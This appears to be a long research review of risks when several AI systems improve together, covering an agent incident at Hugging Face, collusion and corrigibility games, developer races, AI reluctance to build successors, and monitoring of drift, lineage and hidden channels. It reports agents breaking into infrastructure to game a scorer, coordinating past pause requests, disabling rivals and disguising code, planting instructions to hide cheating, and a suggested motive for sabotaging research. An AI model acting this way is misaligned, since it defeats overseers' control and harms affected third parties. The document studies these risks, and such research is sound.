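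The incident began with tasks that the agents couldn't solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Stuck agents looked for other ways to get a passing score, and many looked to Hugging Face's systems for clues about how the automated scorer worked.

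They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had found their answers. OpenAI's version didn't, so it would have accepted answers they already had. The attack did not raise their scores.

The agents coordinated explicitly by dividing the work, giving one another assignments, and using words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other. One agent issued roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. This coordination often failed. Some agents ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal before going ahead.

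It had little in common with a bargain between judges, however, because agents usually shared what they knew without asking for anything in return, though METR did find a few trades. Some agents ran experiments that could end their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. An agent whose run is ending has no later rounds in which others could help it in return, so its weight $\delta$ is zero, and the repeated-game model predicts that it won't help.

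The sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds. Many of the volunteers had little time left or thought they had already failed, and other agents pressed them to keep their promises. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment withdrew when its turn came, because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% soon joined the attack. Anderson points out that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so this figure doesn't describe agents in general. Some agents refused, including one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face's systems and called it "clearly unethical".

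METR's conclusions rely partly on analysis by the same kind of system it was investigating. The team had six days to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of them. One of these analysts described a plainly malicious act without making the malice clear. A second analyst then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the act. METR saw no sign of deliberate lying but couldn't rule it out. Agents had also altered some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though the only alterations METR found were small, obvious tests.

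OpenAI had also weakened the usual safeguards. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks so that it could measure what they could do, and the monitors that read agents' reasoning weren't running. In a later test, giving the model ChatGPT's instructions and harness reduced its tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, although it had improved those monitors with hindsight.

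The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often agents in ordinary products would do this. It is more relevant to joint self-improvement, which would happen in research environments, where developers are more likely to run models with weaker safeguards.

### What training contributed

OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training its models to work in teams. In some training tasks, a model can start several subagents, divide a job among them and exchange messages with them through an official tool.

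Such teamwork is useful. When Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in open-source software, they found 266. Agents working separately had found only 12 of these, though the two methods were about equally efficient on code that both groups searched.

According to OpenAI, the models carried the habit of teamwork over to tasks where they didn't have the tool. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and leave their own. OpenAI's technical report says that training then reinforced the use of improvised channels. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

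The explanation is plausible, but METR couldn't test it because its investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. Agents might also have learned to share answers because shared answers earn rewards. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by training a similar model without the teamwork tasks. Anderson would find the second explanation more worrying, since the behaviour would then be a general strategy rather than a side effect of one kind of training.

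An Anthropic model has behaved similarly. Anderson reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, instances of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. He considers this less serious than the OpenAI case. He thinks Anthropic probably uses similar teamwork training, but he has no confirmation.

The notes in OpenAI's training runs are the closest thing to collusion over training itself that either OpenAI or METR describes, because the agents changed what the model learned by helping one another. If one agent gives another the answer to a question, the second earns a reward it didn't deserve, and training strengthens whatever it did to get the answer, including asking for help.

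But the agents seem to have been trying to finish their tasks. Neither organisation reports agents that set out to shape a later model, or judges that agreed to approve each other's changes. METR also didn't examine whether the research model would have supplied training data for other models, which could have passed on its tendency to seek out other agents. OpenAI has since stopped training and running the research model and models derived from it.

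### Correctable alone, uncorrectable together

A developer who finds collusion needs to be able to stop it. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people interrupt or correct it. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), gives one reason an agent might allow this. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains, the agent has to be uncertain about its own goal and treat a person's decision as information about that goal.

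Suppose an agent can apply a change that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Applying it at once is worth 2 on average. If the agent first waits for a person who can tell which case it is, the person blocks the change when it is harmful, and the average rises to 6.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) studies an agent that faces an adversary and can ask a person for help. The agent typically becomes more willing to ask as it grows less certain about the game it is playing, but it never asks a person who reliably picks the worse option.

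*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that are corrigible on their own can become incorrigible as a group, because each responds to what the others will do.

A small extension of the example, not taken from their paper, shows how this could happen. Agents A and B each have a change like the one above, and each cares only about its own. The improvement round closes as soon as either agent applies its change, and an agent still waiting gets nothing. A does best by matching B's choice, since waiting gives A 6 if B also waits and 0 if B goes ahead, while going ahead gives A 2 either way. If A assigns probability $p$ to B waiting, then waiting is worth $6p$, so A waits only if $p$ is more than one third.

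A developer who tested each agent with a partner that waits for human review would find both agents corrigible. Paired with each other, they could settle into bypassing the person in every round, and neither would gain by changing its behaviour alone. This can happen because the rules let a round close before a person has reviewed both changes. If the round stayed open until then, waiting would always be worth 6.

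Results of this kind show that group incorrigibility is possible and under what conditions, but not how often it happens. Something related happened in the Hugging Face incident, where agents began to treat one another's approval as permission. One agent had decided that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Agents also sometimes held one another back. When one asked whether it could email a dataset's owner, another told it not to.

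### Do groups become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that rogue groups of agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. First, he says, ambitious goals take more resources, so an agent with one is more likely to need help and to recruit others. Ambitious goals may then spread further within the group, because an agent that wants more influence has more reason to persuade others. Finally, any process that shuts groups down will leave the most persistent and secretive ones. He considers the evidence from the Hugging Face incident mixed.

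The incident partly fits Anderson's account of how groups form, since the agents looked for help after getting stuck. But he expects more capable agents to get stuck mainly on ambitious goals, and these agents were only trying to pass a test. They got stuck because many of the tasks seemed impossible. His prediction would require developers to stop giving agents broken tasks, since more capable agents can't solve impossible tasks either.

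Over several days, the group kept trying to get its solutions accepted, with little sign of drift towards larger goals. Its methods expanded much more than its aims. METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour, and an automated analysis found that 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details. OpenAI also describes agents that stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected whatever access might be useful to the group.

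In the experiments on goals that spread by message, harmful goals generally spread less than benign ones. That doesn't settle the matter either, because a harmful goal isn't necessarily ambitious.

A narrow goal can do a lot of damage if many agents pursue it at once. Anderson warns that agents in the same situation can misbehave together even if none has a lasting hidden goal. This risk would remain even if developers showed that a model doesn't pursue one consistent goal across different situations, which they may use to argue that it is safe.

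The evidence on selection is the most relevant to systems that keep improving. OpenAI wiped the message board in early July when it rebuilt the service the agents had been using, and by 8 July the agents had a new one. This doesn't show that a persistent group survived, because the agent that founded the main new board was stuck on its task and worked out for itself that it could leave messages for others. But the research model had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the idea more obvious, and deleting the messages didn't change the model's weights.

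In joint self-improvement, the acceptance test selects among agents in every round. If coordinating raises agents' scores, the test will favour agents that coordinate, whether their goals are ambitious or narrow.

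## Rival systems and developers that each improve their own AI

A developer may start a risky self-improvement process mainly because it expects a rival to start one. Competition can also determine which AI systems survive, whatever those systems or their developers intended.

### Conitzer's game

At an AI safety meeting in October 2026, some participants described recursive self-improvement as a prisoner's dilemma in which starting it is equivalent to betraying a partner. Others rejected the comparison. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses a simple game to work out when the comparison holds.

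Two players, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gets a benefit of 1, and the other player gets nothing from it. Each process also causes each player an expected damage of $r$, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. For example, a 7.5% chance of losing ten times the benefit gives an $r$ of 0.75.

If the damage from two processes adds up, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

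| | **B starts** | **B doesn't start** |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| **A doesn't start** | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Suppose $r$ is 0.75. If B starts, A gets −0.5 by starting too and −0.75 by staying out. If B doesn't start, A gets 0.25 by starting and 0 by staying out. Starting is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore start and lose 0.5, although both would prefer that neither had started.

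In this version, starting changes a player's own payoff by $1-r$ whatever the other player does, so it is rational whenever $r$ is below 1. When $r$ is above 0.5, both players are worse off if they both start than if neither does. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when $r$ is between 0.5 and 1. When $r$ is 0.25, each player gains 0.5 if both start. When $r$ is 1.5, a player should stay out regardless of the other's choice.

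That range is narrow for extreme harms. If a catastrophe would do harm equal to 100 times the benefit, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when each process has a 0.5% to 1% chance of causing one. Above 1%, self-interest alone is a reason not to start.

### When one process is as dangerous as two

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a second process adds to the danger. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which either every such process ends in disaster or none does, and nobody knows which. Two processes are then no more dangerous than one, and each player gets $1-r$ if both start.

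With $r$ at 1.5, if one player starts, the other gets −0.5 by joining in and −1.5 by staying out. If one player stays out, the other does better by also staying out, which gives 0, than by starting alone, which gives −0.5. Both starting and neither starting are therefore stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which players do best by coordinating on the better outcome but suffer if they try for it alone.

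Conitzer compares the players to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights candles, the other gives up a pleasure by abstaining but doesn't make the house safer. He suggests that they might light candles out of habit, having lit small ones for years before only large ones were available. Similarly, AI developers are used to everyone pushing ahead with less dangerous systems.

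The game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma under this assumption, because both players gain by starting. At an $r$ of 0.75, each gains 0.25.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. Suppose a second process adds a fraction $s$ of the first one's danger. Once B has started, A gains 1 by following but suffers $s \times r$ in additional damage, so A benefits overall only if $s$ is less than $1/r$. That limit is two-thirds when $r$ is 1.5 and one-tenth when $r$ is 10. The argument that a rival will do it anyway therefore weakens as the danger grows, unless the two risks overlap almost completely.

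### Falling behind

Conitzer's game has no extra penalty for being left behind. Suppose a player who stays out while the other starts loses a further 1. If $r$ is 1.5 and the risks add up, staying out then gives −2.5 and following gives −2, so following a rival becomes rational again, even though it increases the danger to both.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race in which a company advances by 1 in each round of safe development and by 1.5 in each round of unsafe development. A company that has fallen behind can't catch up by developing safely, because its rival advances by at least as much. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices.

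Racing can also increase the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that speed leaves less room for caution, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they seem, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If haste raised $r$ from 0.75 to 1.2 in the version where risks add up, starting would no longer be rational. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise uses a game in which the harms of winning can exceed the benefits, so a pause may be in a country's own interest.

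Rivals can also speed each other up by learning from each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this with a table of how much each developer's progress leads to further progress in its own laboratory and in others. In a hypothetical case with two laboratories, each improvement at one leads to 0.8 further improvements there and 0.3 at the other. Each laboratory's feedback would fade on its own because 0.8 is less than 1, but with both laboratories, each improvement leads to 1.1 more, which is enough to sustain the feedback. Secrecy between rivals would reduce the 0.3, though competition might also make each laboratory work faster.

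### Would the AI systems want to take part?

So far, this section has treated developers as the players. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. He uses "fears" to mean that a system acts as if it were afraid.

His first premise is that a more capable successor threatens the system that builds it, for the same reasons that advanced AI might threaten people. A highly capable system can have almost any goal, and most goals give it reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Its builder also can't easily ensure that it has the intended goal.

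Even if an AI system copies its own goal, it may not avoid this problem, because the goal may refer to the system itself. If a system's goal is to maximise the number of paper clips that it makes, an identical copy tries to maximise its own production, and the two compete for metal.

The system may also have learned a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Salib describes an AI rewarded in training for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so it learned to collect them all. It still collected them all later, when there were twice as many keys as chests. Similarly, a system trained to make paper clips might have learned to value bending metal. If it trains a successor with the same reward, the successor may learn to value casting metal because that makes clips faster. The successor would be better at making paper clips but worse by the standard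 of the system that built it.

A system that edits its own weights faces the same risk. Keeping a backup may not help, because the altered system would want to preserve its new goals, as Salib wrote in a forum comment under the name petersalib. He considers faster hardware a safer improvement, though he thinks even a large gain in speed could change a system's priorities.

His second premise is that systems will probably recognise this danger before they can solve it. A system's behaviour depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, recognise the risk and align a successor with its own goals.

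| Order of abilities | What the system does | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
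| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib considers the third row the most likely, since easier abilities should come first. Most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would level off around human ability if it were up to the AI systems. If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it too.

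The third premise is that reluctant systems could restrain each other. They might do this by showing each other their code or by predicting what an identical copy will do. Manheim also suggests, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, that AI systems may be able to coordinate in ways people can't.

### Where the argument fails

A system may have no lasting goal to protect, or may not consider what its work is for. An agent asked to speed up training code can do so without considering whether the resulting model will replace it. Today's models already do much of the work on their successors at companies such as Anthropic, which shows that improvement can continue without systems that pursue goals of their own. This doesn't refute Salib, because people direct that work and his argument is about systems that do pursue their own goals.

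The argument also stops applying once a system can align its successor. Doing so would protect the system's own goals, which may not be the ones people want. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues, contrary to Salib, that AI systems that can improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts that incentive but thinks the danger of losing the goal will outweigh it for a while.

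Even if Salib is right, reluctance wouldn't necessarily make AI systems safe to work with. He suggests that they might corrupt researchers' data or add bugs to stop people from building better models. Developers would then have systems secretly sabotaging their research, including research meant to make AI safer.

### How rivals and partners change the choice

Salib's argument leaves open how a particular rival or partner would affect a system's choice. Suppose a system can achieve 10 units of its goal without building a successor, and a successor would achieve 30 if it shared the goal and none if it didn't. Building the successor would achieve more of the goal on average only if the chance that it shares the goal is above one in three.

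Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of building an AI that takes over and leaves this system with nothing, unless this system builds its successor first. Waiting is then worth only 5, so a one-in-six chance that the successor will share the system's goal is enough to justify building it. If the system expects its developer to replace it anyway, waiting may be worth almost nothing, and even a low chance of a shared goal could justify building a successor.

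If a trusted partner credibly promised not to build a successor, waiting would be safer. But if the partner helped inspect the system's own successor and raised the chance that the successor would share the system's goal from 25% to 40%, building it would become worthwhile even without a rival. A partner that runs on the same model as the system might give false confidence, because it could miss the same flaws.

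How a system defines its own survival could also matter. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its current process or its goal, without expressing any preferences. In one scenario, the model had developed a far more capable successor and had to choose how to configure it.

The original models told the successor to follow the operator (the person or company in charge) in 96% of answers. Models trained to identify with their lineage, goal or preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43–48% of answers. Those trained to identify with their weights or current process still told it to follow the operator in about 85% of answers.

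In this scenario the models couldn't refuse to build the successor, so it doesn't test Salib's prediction. In another scenario that comes closer to testing it, models trained to identify with their weights approved of being replaced by an identical system 74% of the time, but by an unrelated one only 18% of the time. The original models showed no such preference, approving of the identical system 47% of the time and the unrelated one 58%. This suggests that training can create something like the reluctance Salib describes, but that these models didn't have it by default. The models answered questions about hypothetical cases, and Hao and Ho did not test whether they would act on their answers.

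### Three agents and one program

An Anthropic experiment shows how such a conflict can unfold. Three agents on a shared server were each rewriting the same program in a different language, and only one version could end up in use. The agents didn't know about each other at first. Each run lasted four hours and used the same Claude model for all three agents, with 120 runs per model.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's script would not shut it down.

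Some runs ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, and some ended when all but one agent gave up. In others, the agents agreed on a truce, often after apologising, removing their malicious code and asking for a person to decide. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, whereas 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

That figure covers only how the conflict ended. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent had already won by force before it reversed its actions and made peace. An agent that behaved this way in a real company could do harm before the truce. The contests the agents used to decide the winner weren't entirely neutral. One agent looked for criteria that would favour its own language while appearing fair, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

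With 120 runs, chance is unlikely to explain the high rate of truces, but it is less clear whether that rate would hold in a longer rivalry. These agents shared a model, which may have helped them understand each other, and they could still undo most of the damage. Winning a run also didn't give an agent more computing power or a better successor for the next conflict. In a long rivalry, an early win by force could bring advantages that make a truce less attractive to the winner.

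Repeated conflicts could also make a rare failure likely. If each conflict had an independent 98% chance of ending in a truce, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one in a series of 50 would not. But agents that remembered earlier conflicts might learn whom to trust and avoid fighting.

The agents' weights stayed fixed, so the experiment can't show how training would affect the agents' willingness to make peace. A company whose agent often gave up its task to end a conflict might retrain it to concede less, especially if a competitor's agent kept winning.

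### Does competition keep whatever wins?

According to the selection argument, if caution slows systems and developers down, the less cautious ones will gain customers, money and computing power. Their methods will then spread, even if most participants would prefer to go slowly. Selection would also work against a model that refused to help build its successor, because its developer could retrain or replace it.

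Having many systems makes restraint harder to maintain. If each of 100 systems independently had a 1% chance of starting a dangerous process, the chance that at least one would start it would be about 63%. Similarity between the systems could lower that chance. If they were exact copies in the same situation and always made the same choice, it would be only 1%, but all 100 would then start the process together.

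Competition could favour caution, but only if the damage from reckless development falls mainly on the reckless developer. In the race in *Humans Are More Diverse*, a company that develops unsafely risks losing all its own earnings, while its rival keeps what it has. In Conitzer's game, the damage falls equally on both players, so a cautious developer suffers from its rival's process and gains no advantage from its own restraint.

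Salib's argument suggests that systems able to foresee a dangerous successor might agree not to build one. But the agreement would have to include new systems as developers create them, and a single system that didn't see the danger could break it. Salib expects coordination to become harder as more systems become able to improve themselves.

A stronger reply is that people can change which strategy wins. In Conitzer's game with an $r$ of 0.75 and risks that add up, starting self-improvement raises a player's payoff by only 0.25. Any larger penalty, if it were sure to be applied, would make staying out better for both players. Customers, insurers or governments could impose such a penalty, but they would need to know when a developer had started. Conitzer points out that there may be no clear moment when self-improvement begins unless people define one in advance.

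## Monitoring a population of self-improving systems

A developer of a single self-improving system can test each new version before keeping it. When several systems improve together, a version can pass that test and still carry a fault from another system, or become unsafe when its partner changes. The developer therefore also has to monitor the lineage of each version, the behaviour of the group, the channels between systems, the independence of the judges and the pace of change.

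| What to watch | What the developer records | What raises an alarm | Main cost | Risk it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | The systems, data and judgements behind each version | An untested version descends from a faulty one | Storage, and a record of every transfer | Inherited traits, and errors that outlast their source |
| Group behaviour | Test results for the current versions running together | The group fails a test that its members pass alone | Many extra test runs | Safeguards that several systems drop at once |
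| Channels | Messages, shared files, memories and training data | Information reaches a system by no approved route | Storage, false alarms and people's time | Spreading goals and collusion |
| Independence of judges | Verdicts on faults that people planted | Several judges miss the same faults | Trusted answers, and repeated scoring | Correlated errors and mutual leniency |
| Pace of change | Changes accepted, and how many had full tests | Changes arrive faster than anyone can check them | Slower rounds, or more testing capacity | Drift that people notice too late |

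Researchers have tried some of these checks, mostly on one system at a time. A fixed baseline takes the fewest resources, and most of the other checks need one.

### Why the baseline should stay fixed

Imagine a system that refuses 380 of 400 harmful test prompts (95%). After one improvement round, it refuses 378 (94.5%). That difference is about a third of its standard error, so chance would often produce it. A developer who compares each version with the previous one could dismiss ten such drops in a row as chance.

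By then the system refuses only 90% of the prompts. Measured against the original, the fall is

$$\frac{0.95-0.90}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.95\times 0.05}{400}+\dfrac{0.90\times 0.10}{400}}}\approx 2.7$$

standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. To see a half-point fall that clearly in a single round, the developer would need about 29,000 prompts instead of 400.

Comparing the answers prompt by prompt makes the test more sensitive. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance of the system losing 20 refusals and gaining none would be about one in a million. But only two answers changed in the first round, and both would be losses by chance one time in four. The more sensitive test therefore still needs the original system as its reference.

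A larger population produces more false alarms. Ten systems tested over 20 rounds give 200 comparisons. An alarm set at two standard errors would go off four or five times by chance. An alarm set at three would probably produce no false alarms, but it would not detect the drift in this example until after the tenth round.

Pooling results across systems can reveal a shared decline sooner. If all ten systems decline by half a point per round, and each answers a different set of 400 prompts, the average falls by 2.9 standard errors after three rounds. But an average can also mislead, because one system falling from 95% to 75% lowers it by two points, the same as a two-point decline in all ten. Gong and colleagues therefore suggest also recording how risk differs between roles and what fraction of the systems exceeds a set limit.

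A fixed set of prompts goes out of date as systems develop new faults, so developers need to add new tests. But a fault that a new test finds in round ten may have been there from the start. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the old tests and also running the new ones on saved early versions. The developer should also hold some prompts back, because a prompt that leaks to one system can reach all the others if the population pools its logs.

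### Finding changes nobody thought to test for

A refusal test won't reveal that a system has started to exaggerate its results. In 2023, Pope, working with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, proposed a way to look for unexpected changes. Researchers collect simulated conversations from a model and its fine-tuned successor. A program groups the texts by content, and another model labels each group. If 90% of the texts in a group labelled "positive statements about geese" come from the successor, training may have made it more likely to speak positively about geese.

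The successor may also just talk about geese more. Pope points out that another group might contain negative statements about geese, also mostly from the successor. Such programs also tend to sort texts by quirks of phrasing instead of meaning, and the labels can be wrong.

The same method could compare each member of a population with the original model. Comparing members only with one another would miss any trait they had all acquired.

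Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, reduce drift to a single number. Their Goal Drift Index compares a system's current answers with its first ones:

$$\text{GDI}=0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}}+0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}}+0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}}+0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}.$$

The first term estimates how far the meaning has moved, and the second estimates how far recent answers have moved as a set. Structure covers features such as length and lists. The researchers set the weights using examples that people had labeled as drift or no drift. The process stops when the index passes 0.44, when quality levels off, or when an answer breaks every rule it should follow.

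Tests of the method used Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness, for up to 20 rounds each. Quality rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The average drift index was between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three, well below the limit. But a separate check found 170 rule violations in the truthfulness tasks, more than half of which were fabrications.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the index measures how much answers change, not whether the change matters. With plausible values for the four terms (0.05, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, in the order of the formula), an answer that keeps its meaning but doubles in length and becomes a list would score about 0.27. An answer that changes only "unsafe" to "safe" might score 0.02 on three terms and zero on structure, for a total below 0.02, though a developer would want it to rank above the first.

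The evidence for the method as a whole is thin. Sahoo and colleagues didn't run the same process without their safeguards, so it's unclear how much drift the safeguards prevented. The paper also gives two conflicting figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks on which the process stabilized. Qwen worked alone and revised its answers in response to prompts, without retraining. The researchers leave joint improvement by several systems to future work. They also acknowledge that the index can't reveal problems the original system already had.

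### Lineage and rollback

When a developer finds a fault in one system, it then needs to work out which others have it. Gong and colleagues propose recording each version, data set and tool as a point on a graph, with an arrow to everything derived from it. They would then measure how many descendants a fault has reached, how many steps it has spread and how long it took anyone to notice.

Suppose three systems reuse a faulty log, and each supplies training data to three more, so the log has 12 descendants. Tests find the fault in two of them and rule it out in five, and nobody tests the remaining five. The developer should report the fault in two of seven tested systems, because reporting two of 12 would count the untested systems as safe.

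Two systems with the same fault may also have learned it separately from a common source. To find out, a developer can plant a harmless mistake, such as a wrong rule about a file format, and let the population run for several rounds. The developer then deletes the original mistake and checks which systems still make it. Gong and colleagues would also continue the run after the repair, in case the mistake comes back. They propose a framework for such trials but report no experiments.

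Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints (copies of earlier versions) and restoring one when safety falls, but they haven't tested this.

Rolling back one system may not remove an unwanted trait from a population. In the earlier example of trait transfer, B picked up half of A's unwanted trait in one round. If the developer then replaces A with a clean copy and trains it on B's output, and the two keep training on each other's output in turn, both end up with the trait at about a third of its original strength. Rolling back both systems to before the transfer would remove the trait, but B would also lose everything else it had learned since then.

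Storing checkpoints is inexpensive for small models. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 20 rounds of checkpoints for ten such models would fit on a 4-terabyte hard drive. The same number of checkpoints for models with a trillion weights would need about 400 terabytes. Lost progress is a bigger problem than storage, since a fault that goes unnoticed for ten rounds may mean discarding ten rounds of work in every system it has reached.

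Wang and colleagues also propose adding outside data, which could make rollbacks less frequent. A small amount can preserve skills. Pope cites researchers at Meta who preserved almost all of a model's performance on earlier tasks by including old examples as 1% of its new training data. Nobody has shown that 1% would also preserve safe behaviour in a population. Pope also warns that a system that selects its own old examples may amplify its biases, because each selection influences the next. People or a fixed rule should therefore choose the examples.

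### Channels and group tests

A developer can log everything that passes through an approved channel, but reading the logs may not be enough. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents with fixed weights developed a covert way to communicate through repeated feedback on their tasks. The agents leaked confidential information even though their instructions restricted this and a monitor checked their messages.

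A hidden channel may be easier to detect by its effects than by searching the logs. For example, a developer could give agent A a random number between 1 and 100 and reward agent B for guessing it, when B should have no way of learning it. By chance, B would be right about once in 100 trials. If B is right ten times, information about the number is reaching it, even if the logs show no sign of this.

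OpenAI runs a related check on its training environment, in which teams of its strongest models try to reach agents they should be isolated from, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It is one of the few checks in practical use that involve several systems at once, but it doesn't cover the permitted channels that joint improvement needs.

A model can pass information to its own successors. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports on misbehaviour by its models. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) describes models that inserted instructions for future versions of themselves, and others that exchanged information through software repositories or websites. In one case, an unreleased model in training wrote instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and hide cheating. OpenAI said the cases don't indicate how often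 its models misbehave.

Even with a complete record of the channels, a developer can't tell whether the systems are safe together. Ten systems form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, so testing every combination in every round is impractical. A developer could test the whole population each round, along with the pairs that exchange the most. Gong and colleagues also suggest tracking how varied the systems' strategies are. A sharp fall in variety would be a warning that the systems may soon fail in the same way.

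To learn whether an exchange between systems is causing harm, the developer needs a comparison. Gong and colleagues propose starting two runs from the same point and freezing one route of change in one of them. For instance, agents in one run could add to a shared memory, while agents in the other could only read it. If safety fell only in the first run, the new memories would be the likely cause. For Group-Evolving Agents, the second run would have added about $13,000 to the cost.

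### Checking the judges and the monitors

Suppose a judge flags 5% of the original system's answers as unsafe. Ten rounds later, an updated judge also flags 5% of the current system's answers. But the old judge flags 10% of the current answers, and the new judge flags only 2% of the original ones. Either the system has become less safe and the judge more lenient, or the old judge was too strict about the new kind of answer. People have to read some of the disputed answers to tell which explanation is right.

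Gong and colleagues recommend this kind of rescoring, which requires saving old judges as well as old systems. They also propose measuring whether an acceptance test favours risky changes. In their example, one proposed change leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and another 30%, for an average of 20%. A test that always picks the second raises the rate ten percentage points above that average through selection alone.

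To calculate this, a developer has to keep the rejected proposals and test them too. In a population, calculating it separately for each pair of agents would be useful. If judge B adds risk only when it reviews changes from agent A, the two may be treating each other leniently.

Monitors have the same weaknesses as other judges, including errors they share with one another and with the systems they watch. Developers can partly measure these weaknesses by planting violations in the logs and counting how many a monitor finds. If it finds 45 of 50, it catches roughly 90% of violations of that kind.

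If the population's own model writes the planted violations, they will probably include few that the model can't recognise, and the 90% figure will be too high. People or an unrelated model should write at least some of them. Even then, the result covers only faults that someone thought of, and Gong and colleagues point out that nobody can count the unknown failures that a test has missed.

### When testing can't keep up

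If ten systems each produce one new version a day and each version needs a six-hour safety test, testing them all takes 60 machine-hours a day, which three test machines can handle. If the systems start to produce two versions a day, the same machines fall another 48 machine-hours behind every day. The developer can buy more machines, but people who can interpret the results are harder to find. The warning sign is a growing number of changes that the population has accepted without a full test.

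Companies also try to define when their research as a whole is moving too fast. Anthropic has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, Anthropic disclosed before its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently" meet this definition. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic already had. Such a threshold is of limited use if the company and an outside evaluator can't agree on whether the company has met it.

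The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Hyperdimensional mentions sceptics who, unlike METR, think spending on computing explains Anthropic's progress. Outsiders can't easily settle this from released models. thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who notes that the acceleration is visible only when the comparison includes unreleased models.

In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identify three figures that would help with monitoring: the share of AI research that AI systems carry out, the computing devoted to experiments that AI directs, and the extent to which improvements come from ideas that AI generated. Neither AI laboratories nor the leading hardware vendors report these figures systematically. The researchers also offer policy options intended to work whether progress is fast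 or slow.

They also treat research agents as a security problem, because the agents have the same kind of access as a company insider. An attacker who took over one agent could subtly influence later AI systems. Joint improvement would give that attacker more ways to do this, since the compromised agent could write to a memory that every other agent reads.

### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies it to models still in training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run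 for a frontier model.

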